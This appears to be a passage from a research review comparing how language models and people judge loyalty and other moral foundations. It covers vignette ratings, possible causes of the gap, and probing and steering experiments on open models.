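| Foundation | 15 models | US moderates | Difference |
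|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.11 | 3.37 | +0.74 |
| Fairness | 4.41 | 3.42 | +0.99 |
| Loyalty | 2.53 | 2.67 | −0.14 |
| Authority | 2.55 | 2.75 | −0.20 |
| Sanctity | 1.95 | 2.10 | −0.15 |

The differences go in the same direction as in Kirgis's study for all five foundations, but here the difference is smallest for loyalty. When models describe their values, they differ from moderate Americans mainly by endorsing care and fairness more strongly. The two comparisons don't conflict, because they use different models and different people, but they make it hard to claim that models care much less about loyalty in general.

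The size of the gap also depends on which country's people the model is compared with. Average loyalty scores differ so much between the nations in Atari and colleagues' survey that a model could score above the average in Japan and far below it in Egypt. To compare vignette ratings across countries, researchers have to adapt some of the acts. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* used translations of 21 of the vignettes and changed the US ambassador who mocks Americans in Great Britain to a Polish ambassador in Germany. The act is still disloyal for Polish readers, but they may find it worse than Americans find the original because of the history between Poland and Germany.

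### Loyalty as the main difference between models

Models also differ from each other more on loyalty than on any other foundation. Kirgis found this with principal component analysis, which identifies the combination of vignettes on which the models' ratings vary most, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation. Loyalty vignettes contributed most to the first combination. The second mainly separated models that are stricter about sanctity from models that are stricter about fairness and liberty.

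Models can therefore agree that disloyalty is the least serious kind of wrong but differ in how wrong they rate it. Loyalty may also stand out partly because people rate its vignettes near the middle of the scale, so models can rate them much higher or lower. By contrast, people rate a boy setting traps to kill stray cats at 3.6 out of 4, so models can't be much harsher.

Models from the same company tended to have similar profiles. OpenAI's models, except for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, formed a distinct group. The human average was closest to the models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI and to the smaller and older models from every company. It was far from the recent, more capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

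The main text of Kirgis's paper describes 21 models and 116 vignettes, but according to the appendix, this analysis used 16 sets of responses and 100 questions, so it may not cover every model.

Kirgis also checked whether models that are strict about one foundation are strict about others, and found the human pattern only in part. Models that condemned disloyalty more also tended to condemn breaches of authority and sanctity more, and these three binding foundations also go together among Americans. But care and fairness, the individualizing pair, were not strongly related, while care was strongly related to both authority and sanctity. To explain this, Kirgis suggests that every company tries hard to prevent toxic output, whatever its models' other values. Some models may also be stricter about everything.

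### Larger models and the human average

Kirgis found that almost every company's larger and more capable models were further from the human average. They condemned disloyalty and disrespect for authority less, and harm, unfairness and coercion more. Kirgis had predicted this kind of shift because he expected reasoning to encourage models to weigh trade-offs instead of applying strict rules, and larger models to extend moral concern more widely.

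This is weak evidence that size causes the gap, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.5 also differ in age, training data and later training. A better comparison would use models of different sizes from one generation, such as Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, both of which Kirgis tested. The newest models in the study date from the first half of 2025, so the trend may not have continued.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* tested newer models (GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast), but it measured which of two violations a model found worse. It can show that these models rank loyalty where most people do, but not whether they find disloyalty less wrong than people do.

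### Possible causes of the gap

Kirgis suggests that companies train their models to be honest and that honesty often conflicts with loyalty, though he has not tested this. Such training would help explain why models nearly always choose truth over loyalty when a dilemma forces a choice between them. It explains their responses to the vignettes less well, because nobody in the vignettes has to lie to be loyal. An ambassador, for example, can be honest without joking about his country.

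Honesty training could still make models more forgiving of candid remarks, such as a mayor saying that the neighbouring town is much better. If honesty training is the cause, models should be more lenient than people towards the mayor but about as strict as people towards the coach who celebrates with the team that beat his, because the coach makes no candid remark. Researchers could check this with the ratings from Kirgis's study.

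Models may also value loyalty less because the people who wrote the text they first learn from care less about it than the survey respondents do. Kirgis takes the similarity between models from the same company as a sign that the differences come from later training, though he does not claim to have shown this. Even if he is right, later training would explain only why different companies' models differ. A leniency towards disloyalty that nearly all models share could still come from text that the companies have in common.

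The politics of the people who rate model answers during training could also explain the loyalty gap, but probably not why models are harsher than people on fairness and more lenient on sanctity. Kirgis sees a liberal slant in the overall pattern, and liberals do condemn disloyalty less than conservatives. But the YouGov survey found that Americans' politics made hardly any difference to how they judged the fairness vignettes and none to how they judged the sanctity ones, although the smaller survey behind the vignettes did find conservatives stricter on sanctity.

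The best way to separate these explanations would be to give the vignettes to the same model at each stage of its training. A base model, which has learned only to continue text, may not follow instructions to give a rating. Researchers could instead read the probabilities it assigns to the numbers 0 to 4, much as Kirgis did for some finished models. Each explanation predicts a different result:

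| Proposed cause | Loyalty gap in the base model | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Already present | Train a model on text from a population that values loyalty more |
| Honesty training | Absent | Train one copy without the honesty examples |
| Raters' politics | Absent | Train one copy with conservative raters and one with liberal raters |
| Size | Grows with the size of the model | Train several sizes on the same data in the same way |

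Part of the gap may well exist in the base model, with the rest appearing during later training. In that case, the further tests would show which parts of the later training matter. Open models would be the obvious choice for these tests because anyone can retrain them. Kirgis proposes experiments of this kind as future work.

### Whether models should match people

Researchers disagree about whether a gap with the human average is a fault. Kirgis calls the drift away from people "(possibly) concerning" and asks whether models should match a human baseline that adapts to the user's politics and culture. The case for some matching is reasonable, because conservatives take disloyalty more seriously than liberals do, and a model that millions of people consult could push them all towards one side's view.

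But an average of people's views can be a poor target for a model, because it may match nobody's actual views and because most people can be wrong about a moral question. *Do large language models rank moral values?* cites an argument by Haas and colleagues that a model with many different users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments. Wasson and colleagues add that in high-stakes settings governed by a fixed protocol, it may be better to apply a single ranking consistently.

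The case for closing the loyalty gap also depends on which acts produce it. Users would probably gain little if a model became more indignant about a retired general who won't buy American products. It would be more worrying if a model were much more forgiving than people are of someone who abandons a friend in trouble. The vignettes can't be used to test for this because none of their loyalty violations is about friendship.

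## Is loyalty represented inside the models?

Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick ranked loyalty near the bottom or near the top depending on which of two situations came first. These models may have no preference about loyalty, or they may have one that is overridden, just before they answer, by a tendency to choose by position. We can't tell which from their answers alone, but anyone with a copy of an open model can also examine its internal activity. Researchers have found information about loyalty inside many open models, though it is much less clear whether any of it amounts to a preference.

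### How researchers look for a concept

A language model passes text through a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called its activations, which the next layer changes. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. Researchers look for loyalty as a pattern across the whole list because they don't expect a single number to represent it.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations. Researchers train it on the activations for sentences about loyalty and for neutral sentences. If it then sorts new sentences correctly, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds.

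Researchers can also compute a direction for loyalty by subtracting a model's average activations on comparison text from its average activations on text about loyalty. They can then add that direction to the model's activations as it runs, a method called steering.

```
direction       = average activations on loyalty texts
                  − average activations on comparison texts

score of a text = how far its activations lie along the direction

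steering:
new activations = old activations + strength × direction
```

Suppose a model had only two activations per token, averaging (3, 1) on loyalty texts and (2, 1) on the comparison texts. The loyalty direction is the difference, (1, 0). A new text with activations (2.5, 4) scores 2.5, the dot product of its activations with that direction. Steering at strength 2 adds twice the direction, which gives (4.5, 4), and the model continues its computation from those values.

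Probes and scores show only that the information is present. Steering tests whether it can affect the answers.

### Reading the foundations from activations

Karami, Zandi and Hatami (2025), in *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models*, found that simple classifiers can identify moral foundations from the activations of several mid-sized models, most accurately in the middle layers. Activations in those layers also predicted how wrong people judged acts to be. The foundations were arranged much as moral foundations theory predicts, and the arrangement resembled activity in the posterior cingulate cortex, a region of the human brain. This resemblance may not reflect shared moral judgment, because a brain and a model could also match if both merely sorted the stories by topic.

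Later work is less favourable to the theory. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate probe for each of six foundations on three open base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each foundation had 40 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. The foundations' directions had an average similarity of 0.26 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions), compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The models therefore seem to represent the foundations separately, with a common moral component.

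Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of the division into individualizing and binding foundations, but the test could not have confirmed it. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.10. When noise was added to the activations, no foundation, including loyalty, was reliably easier or harder to detect than the others.

### Loyalty in 14 open models

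*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed results on loyalty. The January version covered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A revision expanded this to 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of two Llama 3.1 models, three Qwen2.5 models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mistral 7B.

The researchers started with the moral foundations vignettes and used GPT-5-mini to write more, until each foundation had about 200. Human experts reviewed the new vignettes, and 39 survey participants rated them about as wrong as the originals (3.31 against 3.45 out of 5). For comparison, they used a similar number of acts that break social norms without being immoral. They recorded the activations at the last token of each vignette, at every layer, and took the difference between each foundation's average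 and the comparison average.

The resulting loyalty direction points from odd behaviour towards disloyal behaviour. A high score therefore suggests that a text concerns loyalty, but it does not show whether the model approves of loyalty.

Yu and colleagues compared the directions with human judgments by scoring Reddit posts that people had already labelled by foundation. The models received only the text. If the loyalty direction captures what people mean by loyalty, posts labelled loyalty should score higher than other posts.

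The base models distinguished loyalty posts from posts without the label, but only slightly. Among the seven models, loyalty was the least distinct of the five foundations and authority the most distinct. In the median model, a random loyalty post scored higher than a random post without the label about 56% of the time, compared with 61% for authority and 50% by chance. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the loyalty difference stayed near zero throughout the late layers. Yu and colleagues conclude that models distinguish the foundations in a way that aligns with human judgments, but the 56% figure is weak support for that conclusion about loyalty.

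This weakness may come partly from the materials. The original loyalty vignettes mostly show people embarrassing their group in front of outsiders, while Reddit users presumably write about many other kinds of loyalty. A probe trained on the Reddit posts might do much better.

### Distance from authority and sanctity

Yu and colleagues also built directions between pairs of foundations, for example from authority vignettes to loyalty vignettes, and measured how far apart each direction placed posts with the two labels. The January version gives these distances from loyalty:

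| Other foundation | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.007 | 3.777 |
| Fairness | 0.101 | 2.045 |
| Care | 1.661 | 10.414 |
| Sanctity | 2.524 | 17.796 |

Only distances within a column are comparable, because the two models' activations differ in scale. In both models, loyalty is closest to authority and fairness and farthest from sanctity.

In the revision, which adjusts for scale, loyalty and authority are close together in all 14 models. Even at the layer where they are farthest apart, the distance is only 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations, depending on the model. If the two score distributions have similar shapes, comparing the scores of a loyalty post and an authority post would correctly identify which is which only about 52% to 58% of the time. Sanctity is separate from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,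 authority is 0.82 standard deviations from sanctity but 0.07 from loyalty.

People's questionnaire scores show a different pattern. In the sample of 1,282 Norwegians used in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026), loyalty correlated about as strongly with purity (.64) as with authority (.67). But the distances measure how similarly a model represents different posts, while these correlations measure which values the same people tend to hold, and someone can value both patriotism and chastity while easily telling them apart.

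Yu and colleagues suggest that loyalty and authority are close partly because later training rewards following instructions and being a helpful assistant. This can't be the main reason, since the two are also close in the seven base models, which haven't had that training. A simpler explanation is that posts about loyalty and posts about authority often discuss the same things, such as governments and political parties.

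These distances probably also understate what models can distinguish. In the six-way dilemmas of Jotautaitė and colleagues, Llama 3 70B, a close predecessor of one of the 14 models, chose the authority action about six times as often as the loyal one. It would be unlikely to do that if it could barely tell the two apart.

### Steering towards loyalty

Yu and colleagues then added each direction to the models' activations and measured the change in the matching MFQ-2 score. They varied the strength from −20% to +20% of the activations' typical size. The effects for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were:

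| Foundation | Change in score per unit of strength |
|---|---|
| Care | 0.239 |
| Fairness | 0.191 |
| Sanctity | 0.187 |
| Loyalty | 0.081 |
| Authority | 0.041 |

Steering along the loyalty direction had about a third as much effect as steering along the care direction. Still, all 14 models had at least one layer where stronger steering steadily raised the loyalty score. The researchers reported the layer with the strongest effect for each foundation, so these figures are best cases. The models still worked under steering. In the 11 that also took a general knowledge test, accuracy fell by at most 2.25 percentage points.

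Yu and colleagues got better results with a more selective intervention based on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of narrower features. The autoencoders they used have about 131,000 features, of which 64 are active at a time. They steered with the ten features closest to the loyalty direction all at once. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised the effect on loyalty from 0.081 to 0.301, though accuracy on the knowledge test fell by up to 3.45 points.

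It is unclear what those ten features represent. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to judge whether the web passages that most strongly activated each feature expressed a moral foundation. This method found many clear features for care and authority across four models, but no confident matches for loyalty. The researchers attribute this to their sample of only 50,000 web documents. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why these features change the loyalty score.

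Steering towards loyalty might also change other scores. Andersen and Dichas built directions from a single pair of contrasting prompts and added them at a fixed middle layer. This flattened the whole profile of scores instead of changing the scores for individual foundations. Their method is cruder than Yu and colleagues' method, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. But steering could also raise the loyalty score by making the model agree more with everything, and a change in that score alone can't rule this out.

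Yu and colleagues have better evidence for a different direction, which runs from authority to care. Steering a model along it should raise the model's scores for values such as benevolence on another questionnaire and lower its scores for values such as conformity. The scores moved as predicted in 76% of 84 comparisons, which a general tendency to agree would not explain. Answers about political ideology moved as predicted in only 4 of 14 models. Repeating this test with a direction from authority to loyalty would show whether steering can affect loyalty separately.

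### Representing loyalty without giving it weight

A model needs some representation of loyalty to translate a story about a traitor, regardless of how it would judge the traitor. When o3-mini predicted that a witness would stay silent out of loyalty to a friend, yet judged that reporting was right, it presumably represented loyalty while producing both answers. A probe could detect loyalty in both without revealing which answer the model would give.

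Reblitz-Richardson also studied 300 dilemmas in which two foundations conflict. The directions for the two foundations accounted for part, but less than half, of the direction for each kind of dilemma. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as a representation of moral tension rather than a judgment already made. However, the probes could not have detected a judgment, because they were trained to distinguish dilemmas from neutral sentences, not one verdict from another.

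The weight a model gives loyalty may depend more on how later steps use its representation of loyalty than on the representation itself. *Decoded but Unused* (2026) compares an instruction-tuned model with its base version on actions described in more or less sympathetic terms. Both versions represent the framing, but its alignment with the model's judgment was 8.4 times larger after instruction tuning. The study did not test loyalty specifically, but it shows why finding a loyalty direction in a base model is weak evidence about the finished model's choices.

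### Moral content or vocabulary

A probe may also detect words such as "team" and "country" instead of loyalty. Some of the features that Yu and colleagues list seem to have this problem. One labelled "authority" responds to mentions of assistants, including an assistant professor, and one labelled "fairness" responds to text about the quality of medical studies.

Subject matter can also dominate a model's activity on moral questions. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 54 moral prompts, including variations on the trolley problem, and found that the strongest activations mostly represented the particular situation in each prompt.

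*The Straight and Narrow* (2026) offers some evidence against the simplest version of this objection. It trained probes for the five foundations in English and Chinese and found that the two languages share moral representations in the middle layers, so these representations can't depend only on English words. They could still depend on topic, since stories about armies and teams have similar content in both languages.

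A stricter test would change whether the act is loyal while keeping the vocabulary and topic nearly the same. "The player left his team to join its rival" and "The player left its rival to join his team" contain the same words, but only the first describes a possible betrayal. A probe's success in distinguishing many such pairs would be much harder to explain by vocabulary.

### From small models to large ones

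These results may not carry over to the largest models. Outside researchers can't read the activations of GPT-5.2 or Claude, and the open models studied so far show no simple trend with size. Size made little difference to how distinct the foundations were in Llama 3.1, while in Qwen2.5 the 14B and 32B models had weaker and less stable directions than the 7B model.

Larger open models are also harder to study. Because of limited memory, *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) stored the weights of its 70-billion-parameter models at reduced precision when steering them as they wrote their reasoning. The paper builds its steering direction from the difference between stable and unstable moral reasoning, which is more relevant to the question of stable preferences than a direction for loyalty would be.

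### Internal evidence for a stable preference

A model's habit of choosing answers by position could hide a preference. To find it, researchers would need a probe that detects the model's verdict rather than the topic. Llama 4 Maverick would be a good candidate, because its weights are public and its ranking of loyalty changed with presentation order. Researchers could train the probe on pairs of acts for which the model gives the same verdict in both orders, then apply it to pairs for which the verdict flips. If the probe's output favours the same act in both orders, the model probably has a preference that its position habit overrides. If the output flips too, the test shows no sign of a hidden preference.

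DeepSeek V3.2, which ranked loyalty last or second to last in both orders, would make a useful comparison. If it has a stable preference, a signal inside the model should also predict its answers to reworded questions, its wrongness ratings and its choices in new dilemmas. Adding or removing that signal should change choices involving loyalty but leave choices between care and fairness mostly unchanged. If each question format needed a different signal, or if the same signal raised every score, the case for a stable loyalty preference would be much weaker.
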